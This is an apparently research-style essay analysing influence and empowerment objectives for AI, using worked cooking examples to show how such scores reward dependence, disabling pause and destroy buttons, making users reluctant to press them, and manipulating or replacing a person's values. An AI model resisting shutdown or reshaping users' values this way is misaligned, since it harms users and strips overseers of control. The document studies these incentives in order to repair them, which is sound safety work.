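Let y be the power a person has with the AI's help and x the power they would have without it. *Dependence* is the gap, y − x. It is 1 bit if the assistant teaches Alice to cook and 4 bits if it cooks for her. To check whether an objective rewards dependence, a designer can hold y constant, lower x, and compute the score again. If the score rises, the objective rewards the AI for reducing what people can do alone. If the score stays the same, the objective gives the AI no reason to preserve that ability.

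Most influence scores, including channel capacity and Harms's power, stay the same because they measure influence while the AI is working. A score that rewards the AI for its own contribution, y − x, rises. A designer can give x weight in the score by including a probability q that the AI fails. The table shows how Alice's two options score under four objectives.

| Objective | Teaching | Doing |
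|---|---|---|
| Power with help, y | 4 | 5 |
| The AI's contribution, y − x | 1 | 4 |
| Average power, if the AI fails 10% of the time | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Heitzig and Potham's uncertainty-averse form, with the same failures | 3.86 | 3.68 |

Average power is 4 − q for teaching and 5 − 4q for doing, so teaching wins only when q exceeds 1/3. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score, with ξ, η and ρ set to 1 and a single time step, is

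L = −log₂[(1 − q) · 2^(−y) + q · 2^(−x)]

This formula weights having 1 bit 16 times as heavily as having 5 bits (1/2 against 1/32). Teaching scores better when q exceeds 1/13, because (1 − q)/16 + q/8 is then smaller than (1 − q)/32 + q/2.

### What "without the AI" means

Alice might be able to cook eight dishes before the assistant arrives but only two after it has cooked for her for years. The null-policy term in Harms's empowerment score uses the earlier figure, so it doesn't change as her skills fade. To find x, a designer has to let the AI follow its policy for a while and then remove the AI from the model.

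Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that abruptly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off an AI achieves little if it has handed its work to other AIs. A designer should therefore compute x both for a sudden stop and for an orderly handover, assuming in both cases that the other AIs stop too.

### The pause and destroy buttons

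The AI that disables its own destroy button comes from Proposition 10 of Heitzig and Potham. In it, one person has power y while the AI is active and x while it is paused or after it is destroyed. The AI decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, because someone might want the AI paused or destroyed. At each step, the AI expects the person to keep it paused with probability p and to destroy it with another fixed probability. The person can undo a pause but not destruction.

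The AI usually disables the destroy button because destruction would leave the person with only x forever. It tolerates pauses unless they are too likely or the gap y − x is too large. The probability of destruction also affects whether the AI keeps the pause button, but only in a narrow range where keeping both buttons is worthwhile and keeping the pause button alone isn't.

In an example from the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham count attainable goals instead of bits, and each button adds one goal. The person can attain 100 goals with help and pauses the AI with probability 1% per step. The AI's discount factor, γᵣ, is 0.99. If the probability of destruction is 0.1% per step, the AI leaves the destroy button working only if the person could attain at least 92 of those goals alone. If the probability is 1%, the AI disables the button no matter how many goals the person could attain alone.

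For large x and y, the 2026 proof finds that the AI prefers a working pause button to none when

p · γᵣ · (y − x) < 1

However, the proof still enters x and y as counts of goals, although the paper now defines them in bits. With the paper's own formula for L, and ξ and η set to 1, the condition in bits is

p · γᵣ · (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

This condition depends much more strongly on the gap. The next table assumes that the destroy button is disabled and γᵣ is 0.99.

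| Gap between y and x | Highest probability of a pause that the AI accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any |
| 2 bits | 34% |
| 4 bits | 6.7% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

The AI has a stronger reason to keep running when Alice can do less on her own. An assistant that teaches her would always leave its pause button working, while one that cooks for her would disable the button if it expected her to pause it on more than about one step in 15. If the probability of pausing is 1%, the teacher would leave its destroy button working as long as the probability of destruction is at most about 1 in 600 per step, and the cook only if it is at most about 1 in 5,300.

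Heitzig and Potham argue that these refusals, like the false beliefs their AI might spread, are justified because they increase human power overall. But people may want to pause an AI because they think its estimates are wrong, and this AI uses its own estimates of x and y to decide whether they can pause it. The AI may also have caused the gap that makes pausing it so harmful.

### Disabling the button instead of teaching

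If the AI can't disable its pause button, pauses affect the score the same way failures do. The possibility of a pause then gives the AI a reason to teach, and with γᵣ close to 1, it teaches when p exceeds about 1/13.

If the AI can disable the pause button, then once p exceeds about 1/15 it scores higher by doing so and continuing to cook, which gives Alice 5 bits at every step. Teaching her with a working button gives her 5 bits while the AI is active (4 plus 1 for the button) and 4 while it is paused. The AI therefore has no reason to teach her, whatever the probability of a pause.

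One solution is to prevent the AI from trading away access to its off switch for a higher task reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference and off-switch access their own terms, separate from the task reward, and ranks the terms so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. If an influence score were the task reward, the AI could not justify disabling the switch by pointing to the help it could provide by staying on.

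Even if the AI can't tamper with its pause button, it can still make people reluctant to press it. Heitzig and Potham hold the pause probability p fixed, but people may be less willing to pause an AI they can't do without. Suppose Alice would pause an AI that teaches her to cook on 10% of steps. If she paused an AI that cooks for her equally often, teaching would score higher. But if her dependence lowers that rate below about 8%, cooking scores higher, so the AI gains by making her reluctant to pause it.

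Carey and Everitt describe the same loophole in terms of the person's utility, or how well off they are. An AI can obey every shutdown request and leave the person informed enough to make the right requests, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They close the loophole with a condition called *caution*, which requires the person's expected utility after a shutdown to be at least zero, with zero set at whatever level the designer considers acceptable.

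Caution makes it possible to prove that the AI benefits the person. The person asks for a shutdown whenever it would be better, and the AI obeys, so the person does at least as well on average as if the AI had shut down. Caution then sets a minimum for how well the person does after a shutdown. Without that minimum, it would not be enough to show that the person does at least as well with the AI running as after a shutdown. An AI that leaves someone at −5 while it runs and at −10 after it stops would meet that weaker standard, even if the person would have been at zero had nobody installed it.

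Caution is difficult to use because it depends on the person's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, a designer who had that function could simply build an AI to maximize it. They suggest that penalties for large or irreversible effects might substitute for caution. Another option is to require that x not fall below the person's power before the AI arrived. If Alice could already cook eight dishes, the cook fails this test and the teacher passes. If she could cook only two, both pass. But this test has the same weaknesses as the power measure, so many trivial abilities could hide the loss of an important one.

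### Assuming that the AI will fail

Heitzig and Potham say that discouraging dependence would require an additional "tweak" to their objective. They propose making the AI plan as if there were a small chance at each step that it would start acting at random or even trying to minimize human power. Their appendix describes one version in which the AI stops acting, temporarily or permanently, and another in which it becomes permanently corrupted. The designer adds the assumed failure to the AI's learned model of the world from outside, so the AI can keep assuming it even after years of reliable service.

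The first version makes x affect the score and also changes the choice between teaching and disabling the button. If the AI expects Alice to pause it on 10% of steps, an assumed failure that accounts for only 1% of the weight it gives to the future is enough to make teaching with a working pause button score higher than cooking with a disabled one.

However, the assumption works mainly by giving the AI a reason to narrow the gap. For a given gap, it hardly changes how much pausing the AI accepts. It also has little effect on the destroy button. With γᵣ at 0.99 and an assumed failure rate of 1% per step, the teacher's limit rises only from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 300.

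The type of failure in the model determines how the AI prepares. If the AI expects short outages, it might fill Alice's freezer and never teach her anything. If only this one AI fails in the model, it might set up a second AI to take over, and Alice would then depend on that one. To encourage lasting independence, the model should make the failure permanent and have it disable any replacement AIs too.

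#### Choosing the rate

The appendix recommends a failure rate δ greater than 1 − γᵣ. With γᵣ at 0.99, that is more than 1% per step, which sounds small. But if failures are permanent, the share of the future's weight that falls after the failure is

γᵣδ / (1 − γᵣ + γᵣδ)

At δ = 1%, the share is about one half. Teaching Alice scores higher than cooking for her once the share exceeds 1/13, or a δ of about 0.08%.

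The recommended minimum rate depends on how far ahead the AI looks, not on how often such systems fail. A designer could instead base the rate on records of outages, but these would miss other ways people lose access, such as a company withdrawing its product. A designer could also decide how much dependence would be acceptable in some typical cases and work backward to the rate.

Setting the failure rate too high makes the AI less useful. When the score gives failure a 10% weight, cooking for Alice scores higher than teaching her only if it gives her more than 48 dishes. At 12%, it has to give her more than 88. Above one seventh, no number of dishes is enough, because the chance of being left with only two outweighs any improvement in the help. At the appendix's minimum rate, the AI would therefore always teach her, even if it almost never failed in practice and she preferred the larger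 choice of dinners.

A rate that suits a cooking assistant may also be wrong for one that helps with many things, because all its help would disappear at once if it failed. With two independent tasks like Alice's cooking, the AI teaches at least one when failure has more than 1/193 of the weight, and both when it has more than 1/25. An objective based on average bits would keep the threshold at 1/3 for each task. The averse form gives more protection as the AI takes over more of someone's tasks, but it also makes a general assistant more reluctant to take over any.

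#### Planning for a hostile AI

If the AI stops working, Alice can still cook for herself, but a hostile AI could also lock the kitchen. Planning for the possibility that it turns hostile therefore gives the AI a reason to limit what it can control and to keep the destroy button working. In a one-step example, suppose a hostile AI would leave Alice with 0 bits, and that she would destroy a hostile AI 90% of the time and a healthy one by mistake 1% of the time. For the cook, keeping the button then scores higher if the probability of turning hostile is more than about 1%, even without counting the bit that the button adds. This result requires a model in which people can recognize a hostile AI.

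The appendix represents corruption by reversing the sign of the score, which requires ρ = 1. As a side effect, when the healthy AI rates what happens after it becomes corrupted, it gives the most weight to the moments when people have the most power, instead of those when they have the least. With η at 1 and almost no discounting, it prefers one moment at 1 bit and another at 5 bits over two moments at 4 bits each. A designer could avoid this by leaving the score unchanged and altering only the model of how a corrupted AI acts.

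Preparing for hostility may also reduce the assistant's usefulness more than preparing for an outage does. Teaching Alice to cook protects her if the assistant breaks down, but a hostile assistant can misuse any access that a helpful one needs, such as her kitchen, her bank account or her medical records.

### Dependence people choose and dependence an AI engineers

Most people depend on dentists and would not want to learn dentistry. Alice may hate cooking and happily accept 32 dishes with the AI and 2 without it. This dependence is *endorsed* if she would choose it when she knew both numbers and had a real alternative. It is *engineered* if the AI creates or widens the gap between the two numbers in ways she would reject if she understood them, for example by storing her recipes in a format that only the AI can read.

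The values of y and x can be the same in both cases, so the designer needs to look at how the gap between them arose. One useful test is whether another policy would give the person the same y and a higher x. Storing the recipes in an ordinary format would leave Alice's dinners unchanged while the assistant works and make her better off if it stopped, so the extra dependence without it doesn't benefit her. But she may not have time for both cooking lessons and the larger choice of dishes, in which case she can't have the larger choice without the gap.

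Passing this test doesn't show that she endorses the dependence, since she might still prefer the lessons. The best time to ask her is while she can still manage without the assistant and can choose to be taught. Her approval years later is weaker evidence, because someone who can no longer cope alone has good reason to want the help to continue. She and the designer could learn more from a trial period without the assistant, provided she can resume the service afterward.

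The assumed-failure remedy penalizes the gap whether or not Alice has knowingly chosen it, and at a high enough assumed failure rate it overrides her choice. A designer could lower the assumed rate for tasks that people knowingly hand over, but the AI could then raise its score by persuading them to hand over more. The designer would therefore have to check again whether the objective rewards changing what people want.

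## First repair: hold the principal's values fixed in the score

An AI can't raise its score by changing Alice's values if the score doesn't depend on them. Harms therefore takes both sets of values in the power formula from a reference distribution, Q, which the designer fixes before the AI starts work. The AI then computes its score from the same possible values with the same weights, whatever happens to Alice.

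### The same score whatever Alice wants

In the kitchen with two dishes, A and B, suppose Q gives equal weight to preferring each dish, and the AI always brings what Alice orders. The first average in the formula is then 1 and the baseline term is 0.5, so power is 0.5 whether the probability p that she actually prefers A is 50%, 90% or 100%. When both preferences were drawn from the actual distribution, power was 2p(1 − p), so the AI could raise its score by making a firm preference less certain.

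The weights in Q don't have to be equal. If the designer gave A a weight of 0.9, power would be lower, at 0.18, but still the same for every p. Harms calls the extra weight on simple values "somewhat arbitrary", and any other fixed weights would remove the incentive just as well.

Holding Q fixed does not correct the other faults. The policy of ruining the world whenever an order matches the principal's values scored highly even though Q was fixed.

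### No reward for changing values, and no objection

Suppose Alice finds it hard to say what she wants. Whichever dish she preferred, she would order the wrong one 20% of the time. If e is the rate of such mistakes, the first average drops to 1 − e and the baseline term stays at 0.5, so

power = 0.5 − e

which is 0.3. The AI could put her through months of intensive coaching that leaves her blunt and decisive, with a mistake rate of 5%. But the coaching also replaces her values, so that she goes in loving A and comes out loving B. Her power is then 0.45, and the AI chooses the coaching.

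A plan that left her values alone would score just as well if it also cut mistakes to 5%. If it only cut them to 6%, it would score 0.44, and the AI would replace her values to reduce mistakes by one more percentage point. The formula doesn't penalize the loss of her old values, so the AI would replace them for any advantage, however small.

When introducing the formula, Harms conceded that with empowerment as the only goal, "there'd also be no aversion to brainwashing", and an AI that could increase the principal's power by completely reshaping their values would do so.

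A fixed Q also makes the AI indifferent to which mistakes Alice really makes. If people who prefer A and people who prefer B have different mistake rates, power is

0.5 × (1 − mistake rate for A − mistake rate for B)

Suppose Alice certainly prefers A and gets her order wrong 5% of the time, but would get it wrong 20% of the time if she preferred B. Her power is 0.375. A new menu that raises the error rate for A to 15% and lowers the error rate for B to zero would raise her power to 0.425. The AI would adopt this menu, although her actual orders would go wrong three times as often.

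Whether the coaching case counts as an incentive to change values depends on the definition. It does not count under Everitt and colleagues' graphical test, because no path runs from the AI's decision through Alice's actual values to the score. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that deliberately includes side effects, which can do as much harm as changes that directly raise a score. The coaching counts under their definition if it is the only way to reach 0.45.

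### A model in which values change

A designer could use one set of values that belongs to Alice, such as the values she has today, instead of a list of hypothetical ones. Carroll and colleagues built a model for comparing such choices by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. In the ordinary version, the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function rates the step.

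In the extended version, the person also has a *cognitive state*, θ (theta), which covers everything that affects how they rate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both states at once, with probabilities

T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, which can rate any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. Sober Alice, for example, can rate what the assistant did while she was drunk. The best policy therefore depends on which θ is chosen to rate each step. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

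Bob is such a case. The original Bob rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure converts him, and the converted Bob rates it at 100. For each step the system leaves him alone, the original Bob gives a rating of 10 and the converted Bob gives −100. If the system leaves the converted Bob alone for one step, he changes back. The table gives the totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

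| Whose ratings count | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's | 30 | −300 |
| The converted Bob's | −300 | 300 |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Within each column, the system's behavior and Bob's reactions are the same, so only the choice of ratings determines whether converting him is the best policy.

### Using the values a person starts with

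In the first row, the system leaves Bob alone, which seems to be what a designer would want. The result changes if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system. By his starting values, showing him the theories is then worth 300 and leaving him alone is worth −300, so the system would keep showing them. If he lost interest by chance, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not help, because he will probably give the same answers as long as the system keeps him interested in the theories.

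They also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot maximizes long-term approval as judged by Charlie's starting values, it will encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

Lock-in can also lead an AI to limit what a person tries. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues analyze, a person and a robot make soups that each take three onions and one plate. The person gets a small bonus for doing the job they like, and doing a job makes them like it more. Someone who at first cares only about plates would like both jobs equally after delivering one onion. A robot that scores outcomes by the person's starting preferences therefore has a reason to keep the person from ever putting an onion in a pot. A robot that adds up the bonuses as the person experiences them gains instead by blocking the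 plates until the person takes up onions, because each soup gives an onion lover three bonus points and a plate lover only one.

An influence score can produce a similar effect if the designer fills Q with a snapshot of the principal's values. Suppose a kitchen can learn to make only two of three dishes and serves A when someone orders the dish it hasn't learned. At installation, the AI estimates a 45% chance that Alice prefers A, 45% for B and 10% for C. With these weights fixed in Q, her power is 0.45 if the kitchen learns A and B, but only 0.135 if it learns A and C. The AI gains nothing by steering her away from C. But if she comes to love C by herself, the AI will still have no reason to teach the kitchen to make it. With equal weights, both kitchens would score 0.33.

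Scoring by the starting values doesn't always preserve them, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. By his starting values, the best policy for his assistant is to push him to become one. He hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his old values still determine its score. As in the coaching case, the AI changes the person's values as a side effect of raising its score.

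Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how much it might cost people to have assistants that hold them to their past. In their simulations, 1,000 users each have values in the form of 60 numbers. Circumstances favor certain values and slowly change, and users learn to follow. Each user's assistant keeps a running average of that user's past values and pulls the user back toward it. For a single user and steady change, the user's values lag behind circumstances by

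speed of change × (α + λ) / (λ · w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast the user learns. Without the pull, the lag is the speed divided by w, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. At the default settings, with α and λ both at 0.1, the lag doubles. With α at 0.5, it is six times as long. An assistant that only ever uses the starting values has a λ of zero. The same equations then imply that the lag grows without limit, and that at the default settings the user's values move only a third as fast as circumstances do.

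After a sudden large change, simulated users whose assistants pulled them strongly toward their past stayed badly adapted. They kept using their assistants heavily because the assistant's record still matched what they believed. The simulation assumes that assistants pull people toward their past and that circumstances determine which values serve people best, so its results are little evidence about whether real assistants hold people back. If they do, updating the record faster would reduce the harm. But scoring the AI by a record that follows Alice closely would bring back the incentive to change what she wants.

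It may also be hard to tell when a record is out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that AI alignment applications often rely on static snapshots of users' preferences, and that finding out whether and how those preferences change requires data collected over time.

### Using values after ideal reflection

The designer could instead use the values Alice would have if she thought everything through with full information. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Philosophers had long discussed a similar standard, the judgment of an *ideal observer*, whom Richard Brandt described as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Using Alice's idealized values would leave her free to change her mind for good reasons and give an assistant no credit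 for winning her over with flattery.

But someone has to work out what those values are. Alice can't report them, because she has never been in that state of mind. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could be in it, and note that the philosopher Roderick Firth required an ideal observer to be omniscient. The alternative is to infer the values from what she says and does now, correcting for her mistakes. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that, in general, no method can learn people's biases from their behavior, so someone has to assume beforehand what counts as a mistake.

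If the AI makes these corrections while its score depends on the result, it gains by concluding that Alice would ideally want whatever is easiest to provide. When she says she hates the easy dish, it can attribute this to bias. If the designers make the corrections in advance, the AI can't exploit them, but the designers then need the detailed account of what is good for Alice that influence scores were supposed to make unnecessary. Even a correct account would not protect the principal's values. If an ideally reflective Derek would choose poetry, the assistant still has a reason to push the real Derek into a life that makes him hate poetry.

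*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) relies on a future self who will actually exist. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will always shape preferences and propose limits on how they may do so. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, depends on how the person rates the whole history by the values they hold at the end. An AI's policy is acceptable only if the person's dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance. Dissatisfaction is high when the person would have preferred a readily available alternative.

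This limit alone would not protect Bob, because after three exposures the converted Bob rates the history at 300 and can think of nothing he would rather have had. But Kanwal and Tran also require that people's beliefs stay grounded in evidence, that their short-term wants stay compatible with their long-term values, and that manipulation stay within bounds. The evidence requirement would probably rule out the conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran present their formalism as a sketch and leave several choices open, such as how to measure conflict between a person's wants and values.

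### Leaving no goal worse off

A fixed Q lets the AI serve one possible goal at the expense of another. Suppose a kitchen without an AI gets half of all orders right, whether people want dish A or dish B. With an AI, every order for A succeeds but only 20% of orders for B do. If A and B have equal weight, power rises from 0 to 0.1, although anyone who wants B is worse off.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggests a standard that rules this out. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if turning it on leaves people at least as able to achieve each goal in the set as they would be with it off. Turner would allow tiny losses and measure over a reasonable period, such as a year. The standard uses people's real abilities, so it accounts for their mistakes and for how others can trick them.

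In Turner's example, people who leave the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, it decides whether they get pancakes, donuts or dogs. It picks the same thing for everyone, so whichever it picks, some people would have done better leaving it off. An AI can therefore be non-obstructive for a wide range of goals only if people's own choices still affect the outcome.

Unlike a fixed Q, this standard rules out the coaching that replaced Alice's values. Suppose the kitchen obeys orders with or without the AI. With the AI off, Alice wants A and gets it 80% of the time. After the coaching she wants B, so she gets A only 5% of the time, when she orders it by mistake. She is much worse off, judged by her original goal. Turner similarly suggests that if a shopper would end up with blue shoes whatever shoes they had first wanted, the AI that advised them has probably manipulated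 them.

But honest persuasion can also count as obstruction under this standard. If Alice hears a good argument and comes to prefer B, she gets A less often than she would with the AI off, just as she does after the coaching. A designer could avoid this by describing Alice's goals more broadly, as "a dinner she enjoys" instead of "A", but the AI could then satisfy the standard by changing what she enjoys.

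The designer must also decide which goals belong in the set. Turner leaves out torture, for example, and turning on any AI obstructs the goal that no AI is ever turned on. The standard also demands very little when the alternative is terrible. If another AI would soon have killed everyone, an AI that kills everyone doesn't count as obstructive. Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about what an AI does to people's options, and doesn't expect anyone to compute it.

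Carroll and colleagues define a similar test in their model. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values θ that the person could actually come to have. Their objective, ParetoUD, picks a policy that passes this test, provided no other passing policy scores higher under one θ without scoring lower under another. In the conspiracy case, only doing nothing passes, because the original Bob objects to everything else. ParetoUD does recommend action in a case about Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

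Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD because they expect it to recommend inaction in most real situations. Their claim that inaction always satisfies it is slightly too strong. Inaction always passes the first part, since it can't be worse than itself, but Taylor's case shows that it can fail the second. Their practical worry remains, because the more ways a person could change, the more likely that some possible self objects to any given action.

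### Eight objectives and how each fails

ParetoUD is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Which values rate each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards moving the person to values that give higher ratings |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
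| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks values in, or pushes the person into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the AI | Doesn't credit improvements that only the AI could bring about, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
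| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, with no planning beyond the next step | Makes the AI less capable, and still favors clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Under real-time reward, Bob gets 100 points in three steps if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, instead of 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that even if these ratings are right, they show he is better off only if we can add up ratings over time and compare those of different selves. They give an example where this assumption leads to an odd result. A person's original self rates being left alone at 5 and an attempt to influence them at 0. Their influenced self rates these at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone,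 by the same margin. But over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 45. The AI therefore influences the person against the preferences of both selves, because the influenced self gives higher ratings to everything.

### What this means for influence scores

Carroll and colleagues give small examples in which each of the eight objectives either causes influence that seems wrong or permits hardly anything. These examples do not prove that every objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues decided for themselves which behavior was acceptable, and they say that readers may disagree. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose values count. But they assume that the AI knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change, so better methods of learning what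 people want would not remove the difficulty.

Harms's power and Heitzig and Potham's individual score are not among the eight objectives. All eight rate only what happened, while power also depends on what would have happened if the principal had wanted something else, so a designer can't assume that an influence score fails in the same ways. With a fixed Q, power doesn't reward converting Bob just because he would give higher ratings afterward. Power is closest to privileged reward, but it uses a list of values instead of a single correct set. It shares both of privileged reward's weaknesses, since someone has to choose the list and the AI may still change the principal's values along the way.

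One of Carroll and colleagues' arguments does apply to influence scores. They describe a tired woman, Diana, whose AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are the same and change in the same way. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but any formula that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, and that includes any influence score, however the designer chooses Q.

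To tell the cases apart, the designer has to add information that the numbers don't include, such as whether the new values rest on false beliefs or whether the person asked for the change. Diana may have hired the trainer because she knew she would resist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about being influenced. Kanwal and Tran make such preferences central to their proposal, using them to limit which policies an AI may consider.

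## Second repair: penalize the AI's effect on the principal's values

A fixed reference distribution, Q, gives an AI no reason to leave Alice's values alone, which is why it chose the coaching that raised her power from 0.3 to 0.45. Harms therefore adds a *value-change penalty*, a factor that lowers the AI's score when the principal's values differ from what they would have been without it:

score(π) = empowerment(π) × similarity(π)

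As before, empowerment is the power that the AI's policy, π, adds compared with the null policy, π₀. Similarity measures how close the principal's likely values under π are to their likely values under π₀. It is 1 if the AI makes no difference to those values, and approaches 0 as the overlap between the two sets disappears. Harms called the product of the two "corrigibility" but considered the penalty crude and good enough only for toy problems.

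Empowerment still draws the principal's possible values from Q, but similarity uses P, the AI's estimate of what the principal really wants, because those are the values that need protection.

### Measuring the change

Harms leaves the choice of similarity measure open and gives one example, e^(−D), where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

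D = Σ P(v) ln[P(v) / P₀(v)]

Here P(v) is the probability that the principal has values v under the AI's policy, and P₀(v) is the probability under the null policy. The logarithm measures how much more or less likely the AI has made each set of values. D is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how likely each set of values is under the AI's policy. It is zero if the AI has not changed any of the probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

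Suppose Alice would prefer dish A with a probability of 90% if the AI did nothing, and the AI's policy reduces this to 50%. Then

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

and similarity is e^(−0.51), or 0.6. If the AI instead made her certain to want one dish, similarity would equal the chance that she would have wanted it anyway, which is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The penalty is therefore heaviest for giving people values they would have been unlikely to reach by themselves.

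KL divergence depends on the direction of the change. Moving Alice from 90/10 to 50/50 gives a similarity of 0.6, while moving her from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.69. The divergence also becomes infinite if the AI gives her values that were impossible under the null policy. Harms avoids this by assuming that every set of values always has at least a tiny probability.

The penalty compares Alice's values with those she would have developed by herself, so it also covers changes that the AI prevents. If she would have settled on A by herself and the AI keeps her undecided, similarity is again 0.6. A penalty that measured change from her current values would reward the AI for keeping her as she is.

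However, similarity compares only overall probabilities. Suppose the AI knows so little about Alice that it gives A and B equal chances, and its coaching leaves her equally likely to want either dish, whatever she wanted before. The coaching reverses her preference half the time, but the probabilities are 50/50 with or without it, so similarity is 1. The penalty therefore protects people less when the AI knows less about them. A designer could fix this by having the AI compare each possible Alice with herself. The AI would hold her history and all chance factors fixed, compare what she would want with and without its help, and only then average over the possible Alices.

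### What the product allows

Harms multiplied the two factors because adding them would have required an exchange rate between them. It isn't obvious how much change in a person's values 15 units of empowerment should justify, or what units to measure that change in. With a product, the score reaches its maximum only when both factors are high.

But multiplying empowerment by similarity also lets a gain in one make up for a loss in the other. A policy with a similarity of 0.6 scores higher than one with a similarity of 1 whenever it provides more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much empowerment.

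Suppose that without the AI, Alice orders the wrong dish 40% of the time, whichever dish she prefers. With an obedient kitchen and equal weights in Q, her power is 0.1. Honest help halves her mistakes and raises her power to 0.3. Coaching cuts her mistakes to 5% and raises her power to 0.45, but it also moves her values from 90/10 to 50/50. The scores are

honest help: (0.3 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.20

coaching: (0.45 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.21

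The AI chooses the coaching. If Alice had no power without the AI, honest help would score 0.30 and the coaching 0.27, but the coaching scores higher once her power without the AI exceeds 0.075. The more power she has without the AI, the less honest help can add, and the easier it is for manipulation to add 1.67 times as much.

The product causes another problem when empowerment is negative, because a lower similarity then brings the score closer to zero. In the version with a single round, this doesn't affect the best policy, since an AI can always score zero by doing nothing. But Harms also considered averaging the product over many moments, and a good long-term plan can include days on which the AI leaves Alice with less power than she would have had without it. On those days, the AI gains by changing her values. Harms's separate measure of manipulation avoids this fault:

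manipulation(π) = (1 + any loss of power) / similarity − 1

It rises whenever the principal loses power or their values change. For the coaching, it is 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67.

### Steeper penalties and hard limits

A designer can make the penalty steeper by raising similarity to a power. In Alice's case, any exponent above about 1.1 makes honest help score higher than the coaching. But the exponent needed depends on the alternatives to coaching. If honest help could raise her power only to 0.15, the exponent would have to be nearly 4.

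A steeper penalty also discourages harmless influence. Suppose the AI could add to its honest help a tasting session that teaches Alice to tell the dishes apart. She would then order wrongly 19% of the time instead of 20%, but there would be a 20% chance that she came to prefer B. In the last column of the table, a hard limit replaces the penalty, so the AI maximizes empowerment but may not let similarity fall below 0.95.

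| Policy | Power | Similarity | Score | Score with similarity squared | Empowerment under the hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.30 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Honest help and tasting | 0.31 | 0.957 | 0.201 | 0.192 | 0.21 |
| Coaching | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.210 | 0.126 | Forbidden |

Squaring the similarity rules out the coaching, but the AI would then skip the tasting too. The hard limit does better in this example because it allows the tasting and forbids the coaching, however much power the coaching would add. But changes to Alice's values within the limit carry no penalty, so the AI would reduce her chance of preferring A from 90% to about 79% for any gain in power, however small.

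With a limit of exactly 1, the AI could not affect her values at all. Carroll and colleagues found that a similar constraint often leaves an AI with no permitted actions. Harms had the same difficulty with an earlier sketch for the shutdown problem. The sketch awarded points for good behavior and deducted 200 for manipulation, but almost every policy would have lost the 200 points, because almost every action has some small chance of changing what a person values.

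### Teaching and true information

The penalty applies regardless of why a person's values changed. Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse on reflection, even through something as benign as talking about the history of philosophy.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms understates the problem, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Byrnes later added that this might be an overstatement and pointed to a reply from Harms.

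Harms's model offers a partial defense, because it treats beliefs and values as separate causes of a person's actions. Suppose the AI tells Alice that dish A contains peanuts, to which she is allergic, and she orders B. If her values are a rating of outcomes such as "a good dinner that doesn't make me ill", they haven't changed and the AI isn't penalized. But if the designer defines outcomes as dishes, her ratings of A and B have switched, and the penalty is severe. So a designer can avoid penalizing the AI for sharing much factual information by describing outcomes more fully. This doesn't help with facts that change what a person cares about for its own sake, as a film about fish farms might. Byrnes also considers beliefs and desires entangled. If so, no description of outcomes would separate them completely.

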